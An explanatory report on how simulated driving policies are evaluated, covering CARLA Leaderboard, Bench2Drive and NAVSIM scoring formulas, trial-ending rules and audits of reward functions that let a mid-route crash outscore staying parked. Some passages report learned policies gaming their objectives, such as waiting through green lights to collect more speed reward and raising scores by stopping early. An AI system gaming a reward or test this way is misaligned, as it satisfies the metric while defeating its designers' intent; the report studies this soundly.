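# Safety evaluation of learned driving policies in simulation: separating drives that earn reward from drives that become unsafe

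## What is a simulated driving trial, and how can it end?

A driving policy is a learned program that maps what a car senses to steering, throttle and brake, or to a short planned path that a separate controller follows. Developers test these policies mostly in simulators because road tests are slow and expensive, and some of the situations that matter most are too dangerous to stage. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a child running onto the road ahead of the car. The paper's open-source simulator, also called CARLA, has become the most widely used platform for such tests.

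The unit of testing is the trial, one simulated drive that runs from a start point until it ends for any reason. Published rankings condense many trials into one or two numbers. Safety evaluation instead needs a record of whether anything went wrong during each trial, even if the car reached its destination.

### Inside one trial

The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving policies, is a good example because it publishes its whole procedure. Every trial starts from a route file. According to CARLA Leaderboard's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.0*, a route has a starting point, an end point, a set of scenarios (staged traffic situations the car meets on the way) and optional weather settings. The organisers publish 130 routes for training and practice but keep the routes for the online ranking secret.

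The simulator places the ego vehicle, the car the policy controls, at the starting point and mounts the sensors the developers requested, up to eight cameras, two laser scanners and four radars. The policy also receives coarse directions as a list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection".

The simulator then repeats a loop in which it passes the current sensor readings to the policy, the policy returns a control command, and the simulator moves the ego vehicle and everything else in the town forward by one time step and produces the next readings. At CARLA's usual 20 steps per second, a 90-second drive takes 1,800 rounds of this loop. Meanwhile, the benchmark software logs infractions, which are breaches of its rules: hitting pedestrians, vehicles or fixed objects, ignoring red lights and stop signs, driving off the road, and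 failing to yield to an ambulance. Driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic is also an infraction, though it is hardly unsafe.

### How the trial ends

The intended ending of a simulated driving trial is for the car to reach its destination. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* lists the other endings. The software stops a trial when the car strays more than 30 metres from its route, when the policy takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, when the route takes too long, when the policy's code produces an error, or when the connection to the simulator fails for 60 seconds. If the simulator breaks down, the software flags the route as crashed and can repeat it, because the breakdown is not evidence of how well the policy drives.

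That list does not include crashes. On the Leaderboard, a collision lowers the score but does not end the drive. The convention dates from the first CARLA experiments, in which Dosovitskiy and colleagues logged collisions during tests but let the trial continue, so a car could hit a pedestrian and still reach its destination on time. After such a collision, their simulator deletes the pedestrian and soon creates a new one somewhere else.

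In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) changed the rule for their NoCrash benchmark so that any collision above a fixed force ends the trial as a failure. They did this partly because infractions can be hard to count. If a car leaves the road and then hits a wall, it is unclear whether that is one infraction or two. Running a red light does not end a NoCrash trial unless a collision follows.

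Training episodes usually have stricter ending rules than tests. Dosovitskiy and colleagues stopped training episodes at the first collision. The CARLA training set-up in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) also stops an episode after one continuous second off the road, three seconds in the wrong lane or ten seconds of crawling.

A trial that ends early must still count in the results. *WZPlanner* (2026), a study of driving through roadworks, included trials that ended in a blockage, a deviation or a collision in every average, with their penalised scores, and excluded no route for bad driving. But only 211 of the 228 scheduled routes had valid results for all four methods compared. Readers need both figures, because a gap like this could otherwise hide the worst drives.

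### Two ways to learn driving

Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of an expert driver, who may be a person or a program with perfect knowledge of the simulated town. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each observation is paired with the expert's action at that moment, and the network is trained to minimise the difference between its actions and the expert's over the whole recording. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used about 14 hours of human driving. This training requires no crashes, even simulated ones, but the policy also learns correlations that don't explain why the expert acted. In the recordings, a car stopped at a red light is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem and found that it leads to excessive stopping and difficulty setting off again,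 which is one way for a trial to end in a blockage.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy drives in the simulator, a reward function assigns a number to each step, and training makes actions that led to a higher total more likely. This takes far more driving than imitation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their policy for 10 million steps, about 12 days of non-stop driving, and it still did much worse than the one trained by imitation. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy for up to 300 million steps in CARLA and narrowly beat its imitation-learned comparison. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that imitation is still the more common method. It describes reinforcement learning as mainly useful for skills that are hard to learn from recordings, such as interacting with other traffic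 and recovering from the policy's own errors.

### Closed-loop and open-loop tests

The trial described above is a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affect what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, the evaluator gives the policy a recording of a human drive and compares its plan with what the driver did. This takes few resources and needs no simulator, but Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfortably Stuck* that the policy never experiences the consequences of its own actions.

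Many tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts tests by what controls the other road users and where the ego vehicle's observations come from. In a pure open-loop test both come from the recording, and in a typical closed-loop test both come from the simulator. The DriveE2E benchmark renders new observations but replays the other cars from recordings, so they will not brake if the ego vehicle pulls out in front of them. The first version of NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, takes a single plan from one recorded moment and simulates it for a few seconds. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes this as open-loop. It calls NAVSIM's second version pseudo-closed-loop because that version adds follow-up views prepared in advance. It reserves "fully closed-loop" for benchmarks such as Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes with one difficult situation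 staged on each.

Policies that plan well can do much worse when they have to drive. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how well leading policies turn at junctions. On NAVSIM's turns, four policies produced successful plans 86 to 95% of the time. When the same four had to drive turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed 9 to 68% of the time, depending on the policy and simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88 to 100% of the time.

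The usual explanation is compounding error. A small mistake takes the car to a position that the training data do not cover, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. Gao and colleagues measured this in one policy. Inside junctions, its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around a human driver's path in 2 to 3% of frames when they started from positions the human had reached, and in 12% when they started from positions the policy had reached by itself. Rotating the car by four degrees at the junction entry, in the direction each policy tolerated worse, made three policies fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

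Even in a closed-loop trial, the policy may not be what steers the car. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller often discards the steering implied by the policy's plan and steers towards the next point on the route instead. When they turned this off for two much-cited policies on a ten-route subset, UniAD's average score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed. A dummy policy that ignored all its sensors and drove along the route at five metres per second scored 48.57 under the default controller. The substitute steering is a concern for safety evaluators because it can hide a policy's drift and can also cancel its swerve around an obstacle.

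### Reward, score and safety judgement

A drive can be assessed in three ways that are easy to confuse. The first is the reward, which is used to train the policy. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, the policy gains 200 points for reaching the goal and loses 500 for a collision, with smaller amounts for things such as progress, drifting and crawling. Developers choose these weights to help the policy learn, so the weights are not estimates of harm. A reward can also encourage behavior its designers did not intend. Jaeger and colleagues retrained an older policy whose reward gave it points at every step for keeping the proper speed, which is zero at a red light. Some of the resulting policies waited through green lights to collect more of that reward at the next red. Jaeger and colleagues' own design rewards the share of the route covered, reduces that reward for lesser faults such as speeding, and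 ends the episode at a collision.

CARLA's driving score, which is meant for ranking, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, so it combines route progress and driving quality in one number. It also penalises some caution. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, a slow, rule-based driver hit no pedestrians but collected about 4.5 times as many infractions for low speed as their learned policy.

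The safety judgement depends only on whether the trial contained an unsafe event and how serious it was. An unsafe event is a state or action that the evaluator's safety function forbids. The training reward and the place in the ranking do not affect the judgement. An evaluator can judge the safety of any trial from its log, if the log records the relevant events.

### Four outcomes

A trial can end in four ways, depending on whether the car reaches its destination and whether it stays safe. Suppose a truck has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane on a two-lane road, with oncoming traffic in the other lane and the destination a little further on. CARLA Leaderboard's *Traffic Scenarios* includes a similar situation, in which the car must move into the oncoming lane to get past an obstacle.

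| Outcome | The drive past the truck | Completion count | Strict success rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe arrival | The car waits for a gap, passes the truck, returns to its lane and reaches the destination. | Arrived | Success |
| Arrival with an unsafe event | The car pulls out too early, scrapes an oncoming car, drives on and reaches the destination in time. | Arrived | Failed |
| Safe non-arrival | The car stops behind the truck and stays there until the software ends the trial as blocked. | Failed | Failed |
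| Non-arrival with an unsafe event | The car pulls out, hits an oncoming car head-on and gets no further. | Failed | Failed |

A completion count combines arrivals that were free of collisions with those that were not. The original CARLA benchmark counted reaching the goal as a success "regardless of what happened during the episode", as Codevilla and colleagues put it. On its hardest task, driving among cars and pedestrians in the training town, the imitation-learned policy of Dosovitskiy and colleagues arrived in 83% of trials, and a conventional system with separate modules for perception, planning and control arrived in 77%. Yet the imitation-learned policy hit a pedestrian every 6.35 km on average and another car every 3.26 km, against 18.9 km and 16.4 km for the conventional system. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published both sets of figures, but they reported arrivals per trial and collisions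 per kilometre, so readers cannot work out how many of the 83% were free of collisions. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) added NoCrash to its tests for this reason.

The label "failed" covers both ways of not arriving, although stopping behind the truck is a nuisance and the head-on collision may kill someone. In the Leaderboard's sample log, for example, the status line gives the result as failed because the car deviated from the route, and only the list of infractions further down shows that the car also ran a red light.

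Stricter success rules stop counting unsafe arrivals as successes, but they group those arrivals with safe trials that failed to arrive. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Bench2Drive counts a trial as a success if the car arrives within the time limit and without traffic violations. The other three outcomes all count as failures. Suppose three policies each arrive safely in 60 trials out of 100. In the other 40, policy A stops behind the truck, policy B crashes head-on, and policy C scrapes an oncoming car and drives on to the destination. All three have a success rate of 60%, and policy C has the highest completion rate, at 100%. The unsafe-trial rate, the share of trials with at least one unsafe event, is zero for policy A and 40% for the other two.

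The rules for ending a trial also affect which row a drive belongs in. If the scrape is hard enough to exceed NoCrash's threshold, the trial ends immediately and becomes a non-arrival with an unsafe event. Under the Leaderboard's rules, the car would continue and might still arrive. The drive counts toward the unsafe-trial rate in both cases.

"Safe" in the third row means only that nothing the safety function forbids happened. A car stopped in a live lane behind a truck is in some danger from the traffic behind it, but the function accounts for that danger only if the evaluator writes it in. Still, it is natural to distinguish stopping short from doing harm. An experiment in a grid world with lava does so too, treating a timeout as acceptable and a catastrophe as unacceptable.

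## How do benchmarks turn a drive into a score?

Most driving benchmarks measure how far or how well the car drove, then multiply the result by a number smaller than one when something goes wrong. That number varies between benchmarks. On the CARLA Leaderboard, a collision lowers the score for the route by between a third and a half. On NAVSIM, a collision with a moving car reduces the score to zero if the ego vehicle was at fault.

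One imaginary drive is enough to compare the rules. The ego vehicle completes its route, but it hits another car on the way and later runs a red light.

### CARLA's driving score

The driving score for a route is the percentage completed times an infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. A policy's overall score is its average driving score over all routes.

In version 2.0, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* gives the rule, which for the commonest infractions looks like this:

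infraction penalty = 0.50^(pedestrian collisions) × 0.60^(vehicle collisions) × 0.70^(red lights) × …

The imaginary drive therefore scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

Version 2.1 followed in March 2025, after developers had found that a policy could raise its score by stopping early. The CARLA Leaderboard now multiplies the number of infractions of each kind by a coefficient, adds up the results and divides by the total:

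infraction penalty = 1 / (1 + 1.0 × pedestrian collisions + 0.70 × vehicle collisions + 0.40 × red lights + …)

The same drive now scores 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 47.6.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score in 2.1 for a completed route with one such infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50.0 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 58.8 |
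| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 62.5 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Taking over four minutes to get past a blocking scenario | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 |
| Driving too slowly | 0.70 at worst | 0.40 at worst | 71.4 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80.0 |

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount in both versions, but repeated infractions lower it less under version 2.1. A car that completes its route but hits three pedestrians scores 12.5 under version 2.0 and 25 under version 2.1. Version 2.0 halves the remaining score for each pedestrian hit, whereas under version 2.1 the first hit lowers the score by 50 points and the third by only about 8.

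The coefficients also determine how much each infraction counts relative to the others. In version 2.1, hitting a pedestrian counts as much as running two and a half red lights or four stop signs. The Leaderboard orders the infractions by severity, but the weights, like those in a training reward, are not estimates of harm.

The Leaderboard penalises driving off the road by cancelling the completion gained there, not by applying a coefficient, so a car that covers a tenth of its route on the verge and does nothing else wrong scores 90. A short trip across a pavement barely lowers the score unless the car hits something there. Events that end a trial early have no coefficient either, but the car stops earning completion.

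The software applies the minimum-speed penalty after every quarter of the route, and the size of the penalty depends on how far the car lagged behind nearby traffic. A car that crawls through an entire route without hitting anything can therefore receive the full penalty four times. It would then score 24 under version 2.0 and 38.5 under version 2.1, less under either version than a car that kept up with traffic and hit one pedestrian. The penalty was added to address slow driving. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same product formula without a penalty for slowness, and *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) reports that policies on that version drove so slowly that pedestrians became irrelevant.

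### Why long routes distort the product

Suppose a policy hits one vehicle in every kilometre it drives on a 12-kilometre route. Under version 2.0, its score is 16.7 × 0.60² = 6.0 after two kilometres and 100 × 0.60¹² = 0.2 at the destination. Each kilometre adds the same amount to completion but shrinks the penalty multiplier by a constant proportion, so on a long enough route the score eventually falls. The policy is equally dangerous throughout, but its score depends heavily on how long the test lasts. Under version 2.1, the scores are 6.9 after two kilometres and 10.6 at the end. If the infraction rate is steady, driving further never lowers the score under the newer formula.

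The product also makes scores unstable. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, give the example of three runs that each complete 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights. The scores are 90, 63 and 44.1, a wide spread for a small difference in behaviour. Version 2.1 would narrow it a little, to 90, 64.3 and 50. They also report that no entry on Leaderboard 2.0, which has routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, had reached 10 points out of 100 at the time. Scores that low make it hard to tell a bad policy from a mediocre one.

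For long routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues instead use the normalised driving score, which they credit to earlier work by Zimmerlin and others. It is meant to keep a policy with a constant infraction rate from losing points by completing more of the route. They tested PlanT 2.0, a policy that receives the exact positions of nearby objects instead of camera images, on CARLA's 20 official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres. It completed 90.6% of the distance and had a normalised driving score of 28.6. The rule-based expert it learned from completed 92.35% and scored 61.55. Since the two covered nearly the same distance, most of the gap in scores comes from infractions.

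### Bench2Drive

In Bench2Drive, Jia and colleagues shortened the routes to limit how much penalties could accumulate. The benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 metres each, with five for each of 44 scenario types, in different towns and weather. Its driving score uses the version 2.0 product, averaged over the routes, so the imaginary drive would again score 42.

Its second main metric is the success rate, which counts only arrivals without infractions. The imaginary drive therefore fails, and it would fail even if running the red light were its only infraction.

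Short routes raise a policy's absolute score, because a policy that makes a mistake every kilometre or two will complete most 150-metre routes without one. On Bench2Drive, PlanT 2.0 has an ordinary driving score of 92.4, against 97.02 for the expert. These scores are not on the same scale as the normalised ones, but the contrast is still informative.

Each route tests one situation, so Bench2Drive can also report results by skill, such as overtaking or emergency braking. Some of these results are based on very few drives. For example, "give way" covers only two scenario types and therefore ten routes, so a policy that scores 40% has passed four of them.

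*Bench2Drive* originally multiplied the score by 0.70 for driving too slowly, as CARLA does. Most later work omits this penalty and reports a separate figure called efficiency, which compares the car's speed with that of the surrounding traffic. High efficiency alone does not mean the car drives well. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* describes a planner that rates several candidate speeds for safety before choosing one. In one version, choosing the fastest acceptable speed instead of the middle one, with the same trained network, raised efficiency from 176 to 253 but lowered the driving score from 74.29 to 69.53 and the success rate from 49% to 40%.

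Bench2Drive's comfort figure is misleading because it favors cars that stand still. The software cuts each drive into one-second pieces and calculates the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits derived from human driving. A stationary car passes in every piece. Across eight policies, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between comfort and time spent standing still, and the two policies with the lowest driving scores had the highest comfort. Coding errors made this worse by failing cars that were moving smoothly. One error compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates appear about 57 times too high. After the researchers fixed the errors and measured comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, the correlation dropped to 0.06. Comfort is not part of the driving score, so the main ranking is unaffected.

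Leaving out the speed penalty changes the driving score considerably. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the CARLA protocol, which multiplies a penalty for slow driving into the score, from the Bench2Drive protocol, which reports speed separately as efficiency and also relaxes the time limit. Hydra-NeXt, a camera-based policy, has a driving score of 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second, while its success rate rises only from 48.2% to 50%. The eight-point difference in driving score is larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries in published tables, so a driving score is of little use without its protocol.

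Scores also depend on less visible choices, such as how far ahead a benchmark places the target point on the route that a policy steers by. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined two much-cited policies, UniAD and VAD, on Bench2Drive. In UniAD's training data, the target point was typically 5 metres ahead of the car, but in the test it was typically 65 metres ahead. With the controller's substitute steering already turned off, they moved the target points closer to where they had been in training. UniAD's score on the ten-route subset rose from 19.76 to 26.06, and VAD's rose from 52.49 to 59.32.

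Benchmarks also differ in how they handle simulator breakdowns. The Leaderboard can repeat the route, but Jia and colleagues gave it a score of zero, reasoning that some policies had caused the breakdown by driving to places where the simulator fails.

### nuPlan and NAVSIM: scores with gates

A gate is a factor that cuts the whole score, or sets it to zero, when a safety condition fails. With a full collision gate, the imaginary drive would score 0 instead of 42 or 47.6. This prevents a policy from making up for a collision by making more progress, but it also gives a scrape the same score as a fatal crash, and one collision the same score as five.

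nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city driving, has a closed-loop score of this kind. In nuPlan, according to Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, staying on the drivable area works as a gate, while comfort is one term in a weighted average. NAVSIM, which uses scenes derived from nuPlan, has the same design. Its first version uses the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS:

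PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

The two factors in front are the gates, and the terms in brackets measure the quality of the drive:

- **NC, no at-fault collision:** 1 if the ego vehicle causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 0 if it causes a collision with another road user.
- **DAC, drivable-area compliance:** 1 if the whole outline of the car stays on the drivable area, and otherwise 0.
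- **EP, ego progress:** the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely have covered, as *MORE* (2026) explains.
- **TTC, time to collision:** whether the car would keep a safe margin in time if it continued at the same speed and in the same direction.
- **C, comfort:** whether acceleration and similar quantities stay within limits.

A plan that passes both gates, makes 80% of the possible progress and meets the other two conditions scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 92 out of 100. A car that stands still on a clear road makes no progress but can still score 7/12, or 58 out of 100, whereas it would score zero under CARLA's formula. The comfort condition hardly distinguishes between policies, as plans failed it in only 0.14% of Zhu and colleagues' tests.

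PDMS covers much less driving than a CARLA score does, because NAVSIM takes only one four-second plan from each scene. According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), a simple vehicle model follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. NAVSIM would therefore score four-second parts of the imaginary drive rather than the whole. The part with the collision would score 0 if the ego vehicle was at fault, but the part with the red light could score 100 because PDMS has no term for traffic lights. PDMS also gives no weight to driving direction.

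NAVSIM averages these scores over thousands of scenes, and readers cannot check the result by putting the published averages for NC, DAC and the rest into the formula. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against doing so. For UniAD, the averages that Wang and colleagues list give 79.3, but its PDMS is 83.4. One bad plan often fails several conditions at once, and multiplying the averages penalizes that plan more than once. CARLA similarly warns that its overall score is not the product of average completion and average penalty.

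### What the second version of NAVSIM adds

The extended score, EPDMS, has four gates and five weighted terms:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

The new gates are driving-direction compliance (DDC) and traffic-light compliance (TLC), so running the red light now reduces the score for those four seconds to 0. Lane keeping (LK) is also new, and two comfort terms (HC and EC) replace the old one.

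EPDMS also gives the policy full marks on any term where the recorded human driver scored zero, according to *Efficient World-Model Planning via Physics-Guided Search Distillation* (2026). This is sensible when the human had to break a rule, such as by crossing into the oncoming lane to pass a broken-down truck. But the policy also gets full marks when the human broke the rule by mistake.

The hardest test set, navhard, adds a second stage. According to *SV-WAM* (2026), it has 450 real scenes, each with about twelve artificial follow-up views from positions near the end of the first plan. The policy plans again from each view. The software averages the follow-up scores, giving more weight to views close to where the policy's own first plan ended, and multiplies the average by the first score. A policy that scores 80 in the first stage and 50 in the second ends up with 40. *SV-WAM* attributes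 the low scores on navhard to the difficulty of the second stage, but part of the drop comes from this multiplication.

Under EPDMS, a gain on the gates can outweigh a loss of progress. Adding the planner from *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* to an existing policy raised its navhard score from 31.9 to 38.0, even though its second-stage progress fell from 89.6 to 78.8. Its second-stage average for avoiding at-fault collisions, one of the gates, rose from 79.9 to 90.3.

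### Current scores

In October 2026, TFv6 was the leading policy on Bench2Drive among those that drive from sensor data. It uses cameras and a laser scanner, and it learned by imitating a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite. The table compares the results collected in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* with results from the same month that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues obtained by rerunning the released policies.

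| Policy | Collected results: driving score, success rate | New runs: driving score, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 94.70, 82.1% | 94.47, 85.9% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 89.15, 70.0% | 87.17, 70.0% |
| AlignDrive | 89.07, 73.2% | not run |
| SimLingo | 85.07, 67.3% | 87.68, 71.2% |
| PDM-Lite (knows the exact state of the simulated town) | not listed | 96.59, 91.2% |

The best driving score in the original Bench2Drive experiments of June 2024 was 42.91, though the protocol has changed since. SimLingo's score rose 2.6 points between the table's two columns and SparseDriveV2's fell 2, so small differences, such as the 0.08 points between SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive, are no reason to prefer one policy over another.

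TFv6 had a driving score of 94 in the new runs but still failed 31 of the 220 routes. Its two headline numbers do not show how many of those failures were collisions.

On navtest, the standard NAVSIM test set of 12,146 scenes, the highest PDMS in the September 2026 comparison by Zhu and colleagues was 94.9, from a policy called DrivoR with an added search for high-scoring plans. DrivoR scored 94.8 without the search. Under the extended formula, EPDMS, it scored slightly lower with the search (89.0) than without it (89.3). A small network that received only the car's own motion, with no view of the road, had a PDMS of 66.4, so that is a better baseline for these scores than zero. Wang and colleagues report a somewhat higher EPDMS on navtest, 90.1, for SparseDriveV2. Scores on navhard are much lower. The 38.0 mentioned above was the best in its comparison of small and medium-sized models, and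 higher scores have been reported for larger models.

Wang and colleagues also compared eight policies with results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's PDMS and Bench2Drive's driving score. Of the four terms they compared, progress was the best predictor of the driving score, at 0.83, and avoiding at-fault collisions was the weakest, at 0.45. These figures are rough because they rest on only eight policies, and the collision averages all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which left little variation to correlate with the driving score.

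The rankings differed most clearly for SafeDrive, which had the best collision average of the eight and came third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attributed the lower Bench2Drive rank to cautious driving that incurred penalties for slowness and timeouts. Timeouts may be a reason, but the slowness penalty cannot be, because the Bench2Drive protocol they used leaves it out of the driving score. Errors that build up over a whole drive and do not appear in a four-second plan could also have lowered the rank.

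## Why judge arrival and safety by separate functions?

Under version 2.1 of CARLA's scoring rule, a car that completes its route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 / (1 + 1.0) = 50. A car that drives half its route without a fault, then stops behind a broken-down truck until the software ends the trial, scores 50 × 1 = 50. A policy that drives half its routes perfectly and never starts the others also averages 50.

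Nobody can tell from the 50 alone which of these happened. The formula also treats harm as equivalent to lost distance. Completing a route with two pedestrian collisions scores 33.3, the same as driving a third of it faultlessly.

Success rate also hides the difference, because it counts every failure alike. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 trials, times out in 18 and hits a pedestrian in 2. Its developers then make it drive less cautiously, and the new version succeeds in 85 trials, times out in 8 and hits a pedestrian in 7. The success rate has risen by five percentage points, while pedestrian collisions have more than tripled.

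The CARLA Leaderboard log records these events separately, so an evaluator can apply two functions to it. The completion function gives the first car 100% and the second 50%, and the safety function flags only the first.

### What published rewards said about crashing

A single number matters even more in training, because training changes the policy to increase it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how reward functions weighed a crash against progress. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward and task conditions, so they asked the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

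They then calculated the total reward for three imaginary drives. In one the car stays parked, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the last it arrives safely. They could do this for nine of the ten papers, because in the tenth a collision seemed to be impossible. Under seven of the nine reward functions, the car that crashed halfway earned more than the parked car.

The driving rewards discussed here give points for speed or distance at every step but subtract the collision penalty only once. The reward in the original CARLA experiments gave one point per metre. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, total damage to the car subtracted 0.00002 points, and ending up entirely in the opposite lane subtracted 2. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway earns 501 points, one that stays parked earns 0, and one that arrives safely earns 1,003. In a 2019 paper on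 driving through a roundabout, a collision subtracted 10 points, about as many as a car at the ideal speed earned in a fifth of a second.

One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by road standards. They also had to assume some route lengths and left out discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight during training. Discounting would not change the result for the seven, because the crash comes at the end of the drive and its penalty would shrink more than the rewards collected earlier.

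The audit examined reward functions, and a trained policy may drive better than its reward function requires. Safe arrival still earned the most reward under all seven functions, so a policy had a strong incentive to avoid a crash when it could do so without losing progress. The incentive is weak when avoiding a crash means giving up progress, for example by waiting behind the truck.

The way researchers designed these rewards helps explain the low weights. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Thirteen of the 19 papers also used reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that should help, such as staying near the middle of the lane. Eight of the ten papers studied closely did this, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the reward for the desired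 outcome.

### Finding the break-even point

The other two reward functions put the parked car above the crash, so Knox and colleagues gave them a harder test. They calculated how likely a safe arrival must be before driving scores as well as staying parked. If p is the probability of arriving safely and 1 − p the probability of crashing halfway, the two options are equal when

parked = p × arrival + (1 − p) × crash

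which gives

p = (parked − crash) / (arrival − crash)

This value of p is the indifference point. If a safe arrival earns 100 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −100, then p = 100/200 = 0.5. Driving therefore earns more on average than staying parked whenever the car arrives more often than it crashes.

Knox and colleagues convert p, the probability of completing a trip without crashing, into distance per collision. They count p/(1 − p) full trips for every crash and add half a trip for the drive that ended in the crash. At p = 0.5, this gives one collision per 1.5 trip lengths, or one every 15 kilometres if trips are 10 kilometres long.

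If a parked car scores zero, dividing the size of the crash penalty by the arrival reward gives the number of safe arrivals that offset one crash. With an arrival reward of 100 points, a developer who wants to accept no more than one crash per 100,000 safe arrivals would need a crash penalty of 10 million points.

Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to cross junctions with a reward that gave 1 point for getting across and took away 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waits out the 20-second limit scores −1, one that crashes halfway scores −10.1, and one that crosses safely in four seconds scores 0.8. On average, trying to cross breaks even with waiting when the probability of a safe crossing is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five safe crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.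 The strictest of the nine reward functions broke even at about one collision per kilometre.

Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported collisions by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, driving scored worse than staying parked only above a crash rate about 2,000 times as high. So under all nine, a policy that crashed as often as these drivers would still score better than a parked car. The comparison is rough, because police reports miss many minor collisions that a simulator would count, and crossing a 20-metre junction is riskier than driving an average 20 metres of road, but a factor of 2,000 is easily large enough to allow for both.

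### Have later rewards improved?

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the main safety standards for road vehicles contain no definition of safety that developers could use in a reward function. Developers therefore still choose the reward weights themselves.

*A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the car 1.5 points per unit of progress, up to 0.5 per step for speed and 10 for reaching the target, and subtracts 5 for a collision. If the unit is a metre, 3.3 metres of progress offset the collision penalty. A car that crashed halfway along a 100-metre route would then still have at least 70 points, so this reward fails the first test of the 2021 audit.

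The penalty is higher in *Efficient and Generalized end-to-end Autonomous Driving System with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The basic reward subtracts 200 points for a collision and adds the car's speed in metres per second at every step, so about 25 steps at 8 metres per second offset one collision. It also subtracts 0.1 points per step to discourage standing still. The extended version, used in the paper's experiments, subtracts another 200 points whenever the time to collision with something ahead is too short, so the car is also penalized in the run-up to a crash.

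The 2026 CARLA set-up is better than most, giving 200 points for reaching the goal and deducting 500 for a collision. If those were its only terms, 2.5 safe arrivals would offset one crash, which is still a worse ratio than that of the 2018 junction-crossing reward.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another design, which gives a small bonus for every time step without a collision. This raises the parked car's total relative to the crashed car's, but it also rewards a car for doing nothing. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still uses the basic form, adding progress, speed, lane position and a final bonus or crash penalty into one sum, much like the rewards in the audit.

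These few examples are not a new audit, but they suggest that developers still set collision penalties to suit training.

### A limit instead of a price

A weighted sum sets a price for unsafe events, and a policy that earns enough elsewhere can pay it. The formal alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which sets a limit. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. The constrained version adds a separate cost function and a limit d:

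maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

The cost could be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit, extra progress can't make up for it. There can also be several costs, each with its own limit, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains. Pedestrian collisions and scraped bumpers can then have separate limits.

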